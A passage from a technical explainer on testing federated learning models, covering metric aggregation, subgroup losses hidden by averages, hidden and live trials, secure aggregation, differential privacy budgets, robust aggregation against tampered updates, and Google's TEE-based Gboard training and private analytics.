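Many other measures don't combine this way. Precision, for example, is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose a model flags messages that contain typing errors, and two clients have 100 messages each. On one client, it flags 10 messages, 9 of them correctly, so its precision is 90%. On the other, it flags 90 messages, 45 of them correctly, so its precision is 50%. The weighted average is 70%, but the model's overall precision is 54%, because it was correct on 54 of the 100 messages it flagged.

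Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, measured this error in experiments with four clients by comparing the weighted average of the clients' scores with the score on their pooled data. For an image recogniser whose clients held mostly different kinds of image, one form of precision was wrong by up to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. For forecasts of the output of four solar power stations, a measure called R² was wrong by up to 0.26. The errors were larger when the clients' scores differed more.

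In FLAM, clients send the server the quantities needed to calculate a measure, instead of the measure itself. The server adds up these quantities and calculates the measure once, from the totals.

| Measure | Does a weighted average work? | What the server needs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Correct predictions and number of examples |
| Precision for one category | Not in general | Correct and incorrect predictions of that category |
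| F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases found | Not in general | For each category, correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases |
| R², the share of variation that the model explains | Not in general | Squared prediction errors, and squared distances of the true values from their overall average |

R² takes an extra step, because the clients need the overall average before they can calculate how far their data values are from it. If each client used its own average, the totals would be wrong. In the experiments, which used four clients, FLAM gave the same scores as testing on pooled data. The result doesn't depend on the number of clients, since counts are added up the same way however many there are.

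The counts can reveal how many examples of each category a client holds, which may be sensitive. But the server needs only their sums, so secure aggregation can hide each client's counts. FLAM also doesn't correct for missing clients. If phones with little memory take no part in the test, the total excludes them even if it is calculated perfectly.

### Losses that an average can hide

An accurate average can still hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a keyboard model predicts 90% of words correctly for everyone (far better than real keyboards do, but convenient for the example). In a new version, accuracy falls to 50% for 1% of users and stays the same for the rest. If everyone types the same amount, the new average is

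$$0.99\times90+0.01\times50=89.6\%$$

The average falls by 0.4 points, even though the affected users lose 40 points each. If the new version also improved accuracy by 0.5 points for everyone else, the average would rise by about 0.1 points, and the engineers might release it as an improvement. Weighting each user by their number of examples can hide the loss further. If the affected users typed half as much as other people, they would lower the average by only 0.2 points.

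A larger test would measure the 0.4-point fall more precisely but wouldn't show who was responsible for it. Engineers could find the affected users with one or more of these reports:

- The number of phones in each accuracy range. In a test on 10,000 phones, about 100 would move from around 90% to around 50%.
- The number of phones on which the new version does much worse than the old one. Each phone runs both versions on the same examples and reports whether accuracy fell by more than, say, 10 points.
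- Very low percentiles. The accuracy that 99.5% of phones exceed would fall sharply in this example, but the accuracy that 95% exceed would barely change.
- Separate results by language, region or phone model. These would work only if the affected users had such a characteristic in common.

The first two reports need only counts, so they work with secure aggregation. Google's 2019 system could report averages and approximate percentiles. Apple's system was more flexible because it stored each device's results and let developers choose how to combine them. Paulik and colleagues accepted the extra privacy risk of storing individual results because evaluation results contain much less information than model updates.

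Results from single phones can be misleading when each has few examples. If every phone in the test had only five, the model would get two or fewer right on about 50 of the 100 affected phones, but also, by chance, on about 85 of the 9,900 unaffected ones. An engineer who flagged phones with these low scores would flag more unaffected phones than affected ones. Comparing both versions on the same examples removes much of this noise, because an unaffected phone that scored badly with the new version would probably have scored badly with the old one too. With 20 examples per phone, the problem almost disappears for a loss this large, but smaller losses would still be hard to detect.

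*Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) raises a similar concern that models that adapt to each user may help most people but make things worse for some. When the clients are institutions, engineers can report results for each one by name. GovTech Singapore's guide to federated learning, *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, recommends doing this, reporting results for relevant subgroups, and checking that results for very small groups don't reveal private information.

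### Hidden trials and live trials

Users don't see predictions from the unfinished models that phones receive during training, but the training program can still affect the phone. Monitoring of Google's 2019 system revealed that training sometimes ran when it shouldn't have. The four checks before training therefore protect users, even though they provide little information about the quality of the finished model.

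Federated evaluation on saved examples works as a hidden trial, in which the candidate runs on real data but users never see its output. Engineers can also run a hidden trial in real time, with the candidate running in the background while people keep using the old model. Both tests take place on users' devices, but they still count as pre-deployment evaluation because nobody relies on the candidate and the engineers can withhold it. Apple used federated evaluation to find promising candidates before showing them to users, partly because it was faster than a live trial.

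A hidden trial can't show how people will respond to the new model, so engineers also use a live trial, often called an A/B test, in which some people get the candidate and others keep the old model. Bonawitz and colleagues described a next-word predictor that Google had trained on phones, using 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first guess was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for a simpler model, and a neural network trained on a server was about as accurate as the phone-trained model. Live trials added information, because in them the phone-trained model did better than both alternatives. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) had also compared training on phones with training on a server.

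The search filter did worse in live use than its earlier results had suggested. The table compares one setting Google tried with showing every suggestion.

| | Expected from evaluation on phones | Live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions still shown | 75.6% | 67.3% |
| Taps retained | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Increase in the share of suggestions tapped | 17.4% | 14.5% |

The second row shows that the filter removed 22.9% of the suggestions people would have tapped, about twice the 11.2% that the engineers had expected. The filter also hid more of the unwanted suggestions than expected, so the improvement in the tap rate was still close to the forecast. Yang and colleagues described the difference, shown in the last row, as a slight drop.

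The researchers proposed several explanations but didn't test them separately. Only phones with at least 2 GB of memory took part in training, while phones of any size received the finished filter. Participants also needed regular access to power and Wi-Fi, and a round could finish without its slowest phones. People's behaviour may also have changed between training and release. A live trial can include the phones that were missing from training, which is one reason Bonawitz and colleagues relied on live trials to detect bias. But engineers still need to look beyond a live trial's average result, because it can also hide a small group's losses.

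Paulik and colleagues used data on people's devices to tune the settings for personalising Apple's news recommendations on each device. In one project, the tuned settings reduced prediction error by 86% on saved data and increased daily article views by 1.98% in a live trial, with no clear change in reading time. In the other, they reduced prediction error by only 23% but increased views by 1.87% and time spent in the app by 0.90%. Any tapped headline counted as a success in the first project, while in the second the reader also had to stay for a minimum time, so the two error figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a large improvement on saved data didn't guarantee a large improvement for users.

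A live trial is only partly a test before deployment, because the people in it already depend on the new model. If Google gave the imaginary keyboard update to 10,000 people, about 100 of them would get wrong predictions half the time. A hidden trial with the right reports could find the same problem without affecting anyone's typing. It therefore makes sense to run hidden trials first and use live trials for questions that depend on people's reactions.

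If the live trial goes well, engineers usually release the model in stages, so they can stop before a fault reaches everyone. GovTech Singapore advises developers to record each model's version, training settings and test results, and to choose in advance which earlier version they will restore if the new one fails.

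## What do privacy protections keep an evaluator from seeing?

Privacy protections hide individual clients' contributions but not the finished model. Engineers still have every parameter of the release candidate, so they can run all the usual tests on a server. The protections do make it harder to find out which client caused a fault and to check how the model works for small groups. Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, and differential privacy adds noise that barely affects a result about a million people but can obscure one about fifty.

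### How secure aggregation hides an update

Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and the server needs only their sum, 21. Before sending anything, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client in the pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it from its own. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 20, clients 1 and 3 on −4, and clients 2 and 3 on 11.

| Client | Value | Calculation | What the server receives |
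|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 20 + (−4) | 21 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 20 + 11 | −2 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 − (−4) − 11 | 2 |

The server adds 21, −2 and 2 and gets 21, the correct sum, because every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (It is a coincidence that client 1 also sends 21.)

A real update contains millions of numbers, and each needs its own masks. According to *DisAgg* (2026), SecAgg, the first practical protocol (2017), solved this by having each pair of clients agree on a short secret seed, which both expand into the same long list of masks. The protocol also uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. If clients draw their masks from the whole range, every masked value is equally likely, whatever the real value.

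If a phone disconnects, some masks no longer cancel. Suppose client 3 drops out after agreeing on its masks. The server receives 21 and −2, which add up to 19 instead of 12. The extra 7 comes from the two masks that client 3 would have cancelled. To prepare for this, clients give each other pieces of their secret seeds. If enough of the remaining clients send their pieces to the server, it can rebuild the missing client's masks and subtract them.

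But client 3 may only have been slow. If its message arrives after the server has rebuilt client 3's masks, the server could remove those masks and read the 9. Each client therefore also adds a private mask, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains. The server recovers the private masks of clients that reported and the shared masks of clients that dropped out, and honest clients never help it recover both kinds for the same client.

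SecAgg works even if up to a third of the devices drop out, and it less than doubles the amount of communication, according to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019). But it pairs every client with every other, so 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs. A 2020 version reduced the work by pairing each client with only a limited number of others. Even so, by February 2024, Google had used secure aggregation for only two of its keyboard's language models, those for US English and Spain's Spanish. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that secure aggregation made training notably slower.

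With secure aggregation, engineers see only the sum of the phones' updates, so they can't tell whether 21 came from 5, 7 and 9 or from 0, 0 and 21. They can't check whether one phone sent nonsense or, if a fault appears later, look up the update that caused it. The server does have the global model's full parameters after every round, because it applies each sum to the model, so engineers can still go back to a version they saved before the fault appeared.

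A sum can still reveal a single client's value. If the server learns that all three clients' values add up to 21, and later that the values of clients 1 and 2 add up to 12, it can work out that client 3's value is 9. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which a malicious server could reconstruct clients' data from combined updates. Daly and colleagues also warn that a dishonest operator could insert its own messages into the sum to isolate one person's contribution, and they describe a scalable defence as an open problem. Secure aggregation controls who sees the parts of a sum, so engineers need a separate method to limit what the sum reveals.

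### What epsilon and delta mean

Differential privacy puts a number on how much one person's data can change a result. Let $M$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model with added noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that are identical except for one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

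$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much one person's data can multiply the probability of any result. At an epsilon of 0, every result would be equally likely with or without that person's data. At 1, the data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Delta ($\delta$) is an allowance for cases in which this limit doesn't hold, and engineers choose a tiny value for it.

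Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain phone took part in training, then studies the finished model. If epsilon is 1 and we ignore delta, the model cannot justify raising that estimate above 73%, regardless of the person's skill or other knowledge.

To train a model this way, Google limits the size of each phone's update, sums the updates and adds noise in proportion to the limit. More phones in a round allow more noise. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones with rounds of 6,500 phones that had 13 times as much noise, so the noise per phone was the same. The resulting models were about equally good, but the larger rounds gave much stronger privacy.

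In February 2024, Google Research reported epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69 for its keyboard language models, with a delta of $10^{-10}$. It described an epsilon of 1 as strong privacy protection and 10 as reasonable for machine learning. The Brazilian Portuguese model with an epsilon of 0.994 used more than 12,000 phones per round, and each phone could take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

The value at the other end of the range, 13.69, was for a model of European Portuguese. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 830,000 devices were available to train it, compared with 16.6 million in Brazil. A smaller population makes it harder to fill large training rounds without using the same phones repeatedly, so people in smaller language communities can get weaker privacy guarantees.

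An epsilon of 13.69 allows one person's data to make a result about 880,000 times as likely. Under that bound alone, someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that a phone took part could come to think the chance was almost even. The real risk may be much lower, because the bound covers the worst case. A claim that a model "has differential privacy" means little without the numbers. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified from its database, and has published guidance on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

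The noise didn't necessarily make the keyboard worse. In live trials, US English users picked the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often than the previous neural network's, but the private model's accuracy was 0.11% higher. For Brazilian Portuguese, both measures rose slightly. But these are averages, and a model that barely changes when one person's data are removed can't learn a word that only that person uses. For the same reason, it has more trouble learning from a few people with unusual needs.

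### The cost to tests of small groups

After training a model with differential privacy, engineers can test it on public or donated data as often as they like without weakening the guarantee. But testing it on users' private data produces new information about those users. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers a single training run, but not tuning or the use of evaluation results and live trials to choose the final version. To protect users in tests on their private data too, engineers have to add noise to the results.

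Suppose each phone reports a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of words the model predicted correctly, and the engineers want the average for a group of $n$ phones. Changing one phone's score can move the average by at most $1/n$. A standard method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{\varepsilon n}$$

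At an epsilon of 1, the noise for a group of 50 phones is 2.8 percentage points, which is enough to hide a small decline but not a severe one.

Engineers usually want more than one number from the same phones, though. They may want separate accuracy figures for short messages, long messages, names and slang. Each result reveals a little more, so all the results must share a total epsilon, often called the privacy budget. If 100 measures split a budget of 1 equally, each gets an epsilon of 0.01 and 100 times as much noise as a single measure using the whole budget.

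| Phones in the group | Noise with one measure | Noise with 100 measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 points | 283 points |
| 1,000 | 0.14 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 0.014 points | 1.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.0014 points | 0.14 points |

Noise of 283 points on a scale from 0 to 100 makes the result useless. With 100,000 phones, the same 100 measures would be precise enough for almost any purpose. There are more efficient ways to divide the privacy budget, but with Gaussian noise and a delta of $10^{-10}$, the noise for the group of 50 would still exceed 100 points.

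Small samples are unreliable even without privacy noise. If accuracy varies between phones with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 50 phones has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of phones, while privacy noise shrinks in proportion to the number itself. With one measure, privacy noise therefore exceeds sampling error only in groups of fewer than about 200 phones, but with 100 measures it does so in groups of up to about 2 million.

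Suppose the engineers tested the imaginary keyboard update, which failed 1% of users, on 10,000 phones and counted those that lost more than 10 points of accuracy. One phone can change this count by only 1, so at an epsilon of 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 phones, and the engineers could easily detect the 100 or so affected phones. If this count were one of 100 questions sharing the privacy budget, the standard deviation would be 141 phones, and they could easily miss the problem.

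Engineers need to divide the privacy budget only when the same person's data affect several results. If each person's phone belongs to one region, they can measure accuracy in 100 regions using the full epsilon for each. They can also use different phones for different questions. This works well for a language with ten million speakers, but a group of 50 has too few phones to split.

For small groups, engineers can choose in advance the few questions that matter most and use the privacy budget on those. They can also recruit group members who agree to share their results without added noise, although these volunteers may not be typical of the group.

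Google is making this kind of measurement easier. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) lists what teams need to learn about models on people's phones, such as whether a translation model translates one region's new slang poorly or an image classifier is less accurate in lighting that is common in certain places. Google's earlier secure aggregation protocols required phones to stay online through several exchanges, but in the new one each phone sends a single encrypted message. The server adds up the messages without decrypting them, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total, with noise added for differential privacy.

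Google plans to use the system with SafetyCore, an Android service that supports features for detecting unwanted content on the phone. Developers want to measure the detectors' accuracy without seeing the content. The new protocol saves time on the phone and protects the data more thoroughly, but the total still needs noise, so results for small groups remain as imprecise as before.

### Proof and privacy audits

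Differential privacy also gives evaluators a guarantee that testing can't. A language model can memorise rare phrases from its training data, such as a password or an address, and repeat them to other people. A tester can try thousands of prompts and still miss the one that reveals a memorised phrase. Differential privacy sets a mathematically proven limit on how much the model can depend on any one person's data, and the limit applies even to prompts that nobody has tried.

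The usual test for memorisation is a privacy audit. The auditor adds invented phrases to the training data, trains the model and checks whether it finds those phrases more likely than similar ones it never saw. Suppose the auditor's method correctly recognises 60% of the phrases that were in the data and wrongly accuses 1% of those that weren't. With a negligible delta, epsilon must then be at least

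$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.01}=\ln 60\approx4.1$$

If the developer had claimed an epsilon of 1, this audit would show that the claim was false, because at that epsilon no method with a 1% false-alarm rate could recognise more than 2.7% of the phrases. The auditor would need to have used enough phrases to rule out luck. An audit can therefore catch a programming mistake that breaks the guarantee. A failed attempt to recognise the phrases proves much less, because another auditor might succeed with a better method.

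For some models, audits are the only evidence of privacy. Daly and colleagues explain that when Google trained its smart text selection model, phones added the noise themselves, and the amount was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. For the keyboard models with formal guarantees, audits complement the proof. Google Research mentions studies suggesting that such models may be more private than their worst-case bounds imply.

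In the keyboard system that Xu and colleagues describe, the proof holds only if the server adds the noise correctly, so users have to trust Google to do that. The guarantee also applies to each device separately, so it is weaker for someone who types on two phones that both take part.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) describes one way to check the server. Protected hardware produces proofs of what the server did, and some of the clients in each round check them. The paper reports that this added only a small, constant amount of work for clients.

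Such proofs concern the training process rather than the model's quality. A server could follow every step correctly and still produce a keyboard model that works badly for Welsh speakers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verifiable federated learning, makes the same distinction and notes that standard evaluation can often measure quality efficiently.

### Contributions that harm the model

Some clients send updates that make the model worse. A phone may be faulty, a hospital may have mislabelled its images, or someone may be trying to cause damage. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that a system looking for bad updates can't distinguish deliberate damage from accidental failure. Testing the finished model catches damage that lowers its overall accuracy, but a client can also introduce harmful behaviour that ordinary tests don't trigger.

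One defence is to combine the updates in a way that gives extreme values less influence, such as taking their median instead of their mean. Suppose five clients send the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100 for the same parameter. The mean is 20.8, far from the value four of the clients sent. The median, the middle value when they are sorted, is 1, and it would stay 1 however large the fifth value was.

To find a median, the server has to put the clients' values in order. Secure aggregation would give it only the sum, 104, which would be the same if all five clients had sent 20.8. Hiding the individual values protects clients' privacy, but it also prevents the server from using the median to protect the model.

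The median can also exclude honest users. The client that sent 100 may belong to someone who writes in a dialect that the other four don't use, and for whom a much higher value is correct. Taking the median discards that value just as it would discard a saboteur's. Clients' data in federated learning often differ for good reasons, so this can make the model worse for people it already serves badly.

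Several other rules are in use:

- A size limit scales down any update that is too large, then takes the mean. With a limit of 2, the five values become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and their mean is 1.2.
- A trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- Krum chooses the single update that is closest to its nearest neighbours and discards all the others.
- FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one the server has computed from a small data set it trusts. If that data set contains no examples of a dialect, honest users of the dialect may lose influence.

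Shejwalkar and colleagues compared many such rules on an image recogniser trained across 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging, a size limit and a trimmed mean each produced a model with 86.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 84.2% with the median and to 46.9% with Krum, which keeps only one client's update in each round and so discards most of what the others have learned.

### How large the threat is

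Many studies of harmful clients have assumed that at least a quarter of participants work against the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that this is unrealistic for a large service. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach a quarter. The researchers instead considered cases where 0.1% of clients have tampered training data or 0.01% send tampered updates. The table gives the accuracy of three models trained with plain averaging.

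| What the model recognises | No harmful clients | 0.1% with tampered data | 0.01% with tampered updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Objects in photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Types of shopper | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice. Their results for tampered data support this better than those for tampered updates, which lowered the accuracy of two models by 9 or 10 points. 0.01% of a billion phones is still 100,000, which would be hard but perhaps not impossible for a determined group to control. Their tests of simple defences are stronger evidence. With a robust rule such as a limit on the size of updates, accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were harmful.

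The study covered only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, which a test before release would probably catch anyway. It didn't measure how well the defences work against hidden behaviour, where evaluators most need help. A limit on update size restricts how much one client can change the model in a round, whatever the client's purpose, but it doesn't show whether a client that stays within the limit is honest.

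Tampering is a smaller threat when the participants are institutions, an arrangement called cross-silo learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that tampered data had no effect in their cross-silo tests. They also argued that tampered updates are unlikely to be a major risk where contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. Accidental faults can still occur, and each client has more influence on the model because there are few of them.

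### Screening updates that nobody can read

It is easier to screen updates while keeping them secret when the server needs to know little about each one. One compromise is to run secure aggregation separately for small groups of clients and compare the results. Suppose fifteen clients form five groups of three, and every client sends 1 except for one that sends 100. The groups' averages are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 34, and their median is 1. However, the two honest clients grouped with the bad one also lose their influence, and each client's update is combined with only two others instead of fourteen, which makes it less private.

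Cryptographers have also developed ways for a client to prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. These proofs suit federated learning well because size limits were so effective in the 2021 tests.

Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, go further and apply rules such as the trimmed mean to encrypted updates. Their method needs at least two servers and works roughly as follows:

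1. The servers jointly create a secret random number that none of them knows.
2. Each client multiplies its update by this number while the number is encrypted, divides the result into parts and sends one part to each server.
3. The servers calculate the differences between clients' values without decrypting the values themselves.
4. Together, they decrypt the differences, which the secret number has scaled up.
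5. They use the differences to put the clients in order, drop the extremes and average the rest.

If the secret number is 37, the difference between the values 100 and 1 appears as 3,663 (99 × 37). The servers can determine which client has the larger value but not what either value is. A further random amount keeps a client from using its own value to work out the secret number, which it could then pass to a server.

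All the servers have to cooperate to decrypt anything, so one honest server is enough to protect the clients' updates. Each server also checks the others' calculations and stops if they are wrong. These protections depend on the servers being independent, because if one company runs them all, clients have to trust that company.

Kasyap and colleagues tested the method with up to 200 clients. For an image recogniser with 273,000 parameters, accuracy was around 90% without harmful clients and fell only slightly when 40% of clients were harmful. Some tests involved attempts to introduce hidden behaviour, but high overall accuracy doesn't show that these attempts failed.

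The cost depends heavily on the rule. The table gives the traffic for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers.

| Rule | 10 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 0.005 GB | 0.005 GB |
| FLTrust | 0.026 GB | 0.53 GB |
| Trimmed mean | 0.061 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Krum | 0.11 GB | 26 GB |

These amounts might be acceptable for twenty hospitals but not for a phone keyboard. Google's rounds had at least 6,500 phones, and its smallest keyboard language model had 2.4 million parameters. Even if traffic grew only in proportion to the number of clients and parameters, a trimmed mean would need about 4,600 GB per round, and training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. Of these rules, only a size limit looks likely to keep traffic low enough at that scale.

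Honest users with unusual data are hard to distinguish from saboteurs, whether or not the server can read their updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work had combined secrecy with screening when clients' data were similar, and addresses the harder case in which their data differ. An update from a saboteur and one from the only Welsh speaker in the round may both look unlike all the others. Telling them apart requires knowing more about the clients, which is possible with twenty named hospitals but not with thousands of anonymous phones.

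## Does training inside protected servers make testing easier?

Training on protected servers makes it easier to test a model on real users' data, because the data are already on the server and testers don't have to wait for phones. But testers still can't read the examples that a model gets wrong, and they have to plan the general form of their tests before the data arrive. The main example is the new training system for Gboard, which Daly and colleagues announced on 2 October 2026. They have published results for training models with it but not for running tests on the uploaded data, so we can judge its value to testers mostly from its design.

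### How the system works

The operator of an ordinary server can inspect the memory of any program running on it. A TEE prevents this by encrypting the program's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. It also provides attestation, which lets someone check remotely what software is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how attestation works on AMD chips, one of the two kinds that Google uses. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes if the software does, and signs it. A chain of certificates leading back to AMD shows that the signature is genuine.

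Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, proposed using TEEs to let phones upload data that only approved programs could read. In the 2026 system, training a keyboard model works like this:

1. Engineers write a training program and put it in an access policy, which lists the programs that may use the data and the fingerprints of the software that will run them. They publish the policy in a public log designed to resist tampering.
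2. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in TEEs. It checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them. It then has nothing more to do.
4. The key service checks the fingerprint of any server program that asks for a decryption key, and releases the key only if the policy lists that program.
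5. The program trains the model inside the TEEs, sharing the work among several machines if necessary.
6. The program releases versions of the model with noise added for differential privacy. Google's engineers can read these versions but not the examples.
7. The key service erases its keys after a set time, and nobody can decrypt the uploads any longer.

Outsiders can't verify the last step. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the key service has no trusted clock of its own, so it relies on the operator's. A badly wrong clock would stop phones from uploading, which gives the operator a reason to keep it accurate.

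The key service also prevents programs from releasing the same result twice. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart only from round 200 or later. If it could restart from an earlier round, an operator could keep crashing it, collect several versions of the same model with different noise, and average them to remove some of the noise.

| | Earlier system | 2026 system |
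|---|---|---|
| Where gradient computation happens | On phones | In TEEs on servers |
| What phones upload | Model updates | Encrypted training examples |
| When phones must be available | During a training round | Long enough to upload |
| Who can check the server's code | Nobody outside the company | Anyone, for the parts that affect privacy |
| Which phones contribute | Those that receive a training task and finish it | Those that upload suitable data before training starts |

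Users can opt out of both systems.

### What Google's experiments found

The new system trained on data from many more phones than the earlier one. In the earlier system, Google trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. During that time, 35.5 million phones were available for training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one.

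With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that didn't upload had no suitable data. Each training run had 19.5 million places to fill (3,000 × 6,500), so a contributing phone took part about 2.3 times on average in the old system and 1.1 times in the new one. People whose phones are rarely on Wi-Fi and charging are still likely to be missing.

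Using each phone less often also improves privacy. Daly and colleagues measured this with zCDP, a form of differential privacy in which lower numbers again mean stronger protection. To train an English model for 5,000 rounds with a zCDP of 0.232, the new system needed a noise level of 5.16, compared with 9.54 for the old one. Each phone took part at most three times in the new system, at least 1,822 rounds apart, compared with up to eight times in the old one, as few as 561 rounds apart.

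Google then ran a live trial of English models, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. Google found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people changed Gboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Daly and colleagues describe this as a privacy budget three times smaller. The improvement looks less dramatic in terms of epsilon. A standard formula converts a zCDP of $\rho$ into an upper limit on epsilon:

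$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With a delta of $10^{-10}$, the new model has an epsilon of about 4.7, still a substantial improvement over the old model's epsilon of about 8.3.

The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. Daly and colleagues say that the new system produces more accurate models, but in the live trial usability was similar and privacy was stronger. They base their accuracy claim mainly on the system needing less noise for a given level of privacy. They tried only one configuration for each model, so better settings might improve the results.

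So far, Google has used the system for models with up to 10 million parameters, which phones could already train. The experiments used as few as 14 machines without graphics processors. Training much larger models would probably require those processors and faster communication between machines.

### What testers gain and what they still can't do

Daly and colleagues mention that the system can run evaluation programs as well as training programs. They also suggest that a single program could try several training settings, stop the unpromising ones early and choose what to try next. The other advantages for testers are inferences from the design.

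In federated evaluation on phones, engineers have to send out each candidate model and wait for enough phones to run it. If the examples are already on the server, engineers can test a candidate as soon as it is ready. They can also test two candidates on the same examples, so neither looks worse because of the time of day it ran.

Engineers could also set aside some phones' data for testing. If they reserved one million of the 17.8 million Japanese uploads, privacy noise would barely affect the overall results, even if 100 questions shared the privacy budget. But results for small groups would be as imprecise as in a test on phones.

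Because the access policy is fixed when phones upload their data, a tester who later suspects that the model handles surnames badly can't write a new program and run it on the old uploads. Engineers could partly get around this by declaring a general test program in advance and later giving it a new candidate model or a new rule for marking answers. This is possible because programs can load some information while they run, including settings and confidential code for processing each user's data. Engineers would still have to decide beforehand how the program would combine the answers and how much noise it would add.

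Testers also can't look at individual failures. In ordinary development, an engineer might read fifty wrong predictions and notice that most of them follow an emoji. In a TEE, the engineer has to suspect emoji first, then run a program that counts the errors that follow an emoji and those that don't. Testing on phones has the same drawback.

Anything the program releases has to meet the policy's privacy claim, so there is good reason to train and test on data from different phones. Engineers can't repeat a test to average out its noise unless the policy allows for the extra results.

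Testing also has a deadline because the keys expire. Daly and colleagues give an example with keys that last 30 days. If Google spent six days collecting data and three weeks training on them, it would have about three days left to test the finished model on the same uploads. It could collect new data for the test instead, and these might better reflect how people type now. But if someone reported a fault six months later, nobody could rerun the test on the original data.

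These limits don't apply to tests on public or donated data. Engineers still need real phones to find out whether the model is fast enough on a cheap device, whatever data they use.

### Asking a language model to read the records

Google used this approach for statistics before it used it for training. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes using it to find common words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. The new method found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days, while the previous one took weeks. Because the server could prove that it added the noise correctly, phones no longer had to add as much. The epsilon that held even against a dishonest server fell from 10 per day to about 1.1 per week.

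Unlike counting words, judging a summary or a conversation requires something that can read it, so Google uses a language model in a system called provably private insights. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system's use with Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarises recordings. Some users who have agreed to help improve the app upload encrypted transcripts. Inside a TEE, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with about 4 billion parameters assigns each transcript to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The TEE releases only the total for each category, with noise added.

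Developers can change the language model's instructions, for instance to ask whether the user seems frustrated, without weakening the privacy guarantee. Even if a developer wrote a question to single out one person, the noise would hide the answer about that person. The software also clears the language model's working state after each upload, so one person's transcript can't influence how the model processes the next.

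Lagzdin and Ramage report an epsilon of 1 for each user in their published example. But Cheu and colleagues add that the system protects each upload separately, so developers have to schedule uploads carefully for the privacy guarantee to cover everything a user sends in a week.

The same approach could help with unreadable failures. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest using a language model in the TEE to mark Recorder's summaries, since artificial test recordings may not resemble real ones. They don't report any results from doing this. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* lists detailed automatic marking among the things faster hardware would make possible. The current system runs without graphics processors and handles up to roughly 100,000 records per batch.

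An automatic marker also makes mistakes, and nobody can read the summaries to find them. Suppose 2% of Recorder's summaries are bad. The marker catches 80% of the bad ones but also wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The reported share of bad summaries will be

$$0.02\times0.80+0.98\times0.05=6.5\%$$

This is more than three times the true figure, and collecting more transcripts wouldn't correct it. If a new version of the app doubled the true share to 4%, the reported share would rise only to 8%. Engineers could estimate the marker's error rates by having people judge donated recordings and comparing their decisions with the marker's, as long as those recordings resembled private ones.

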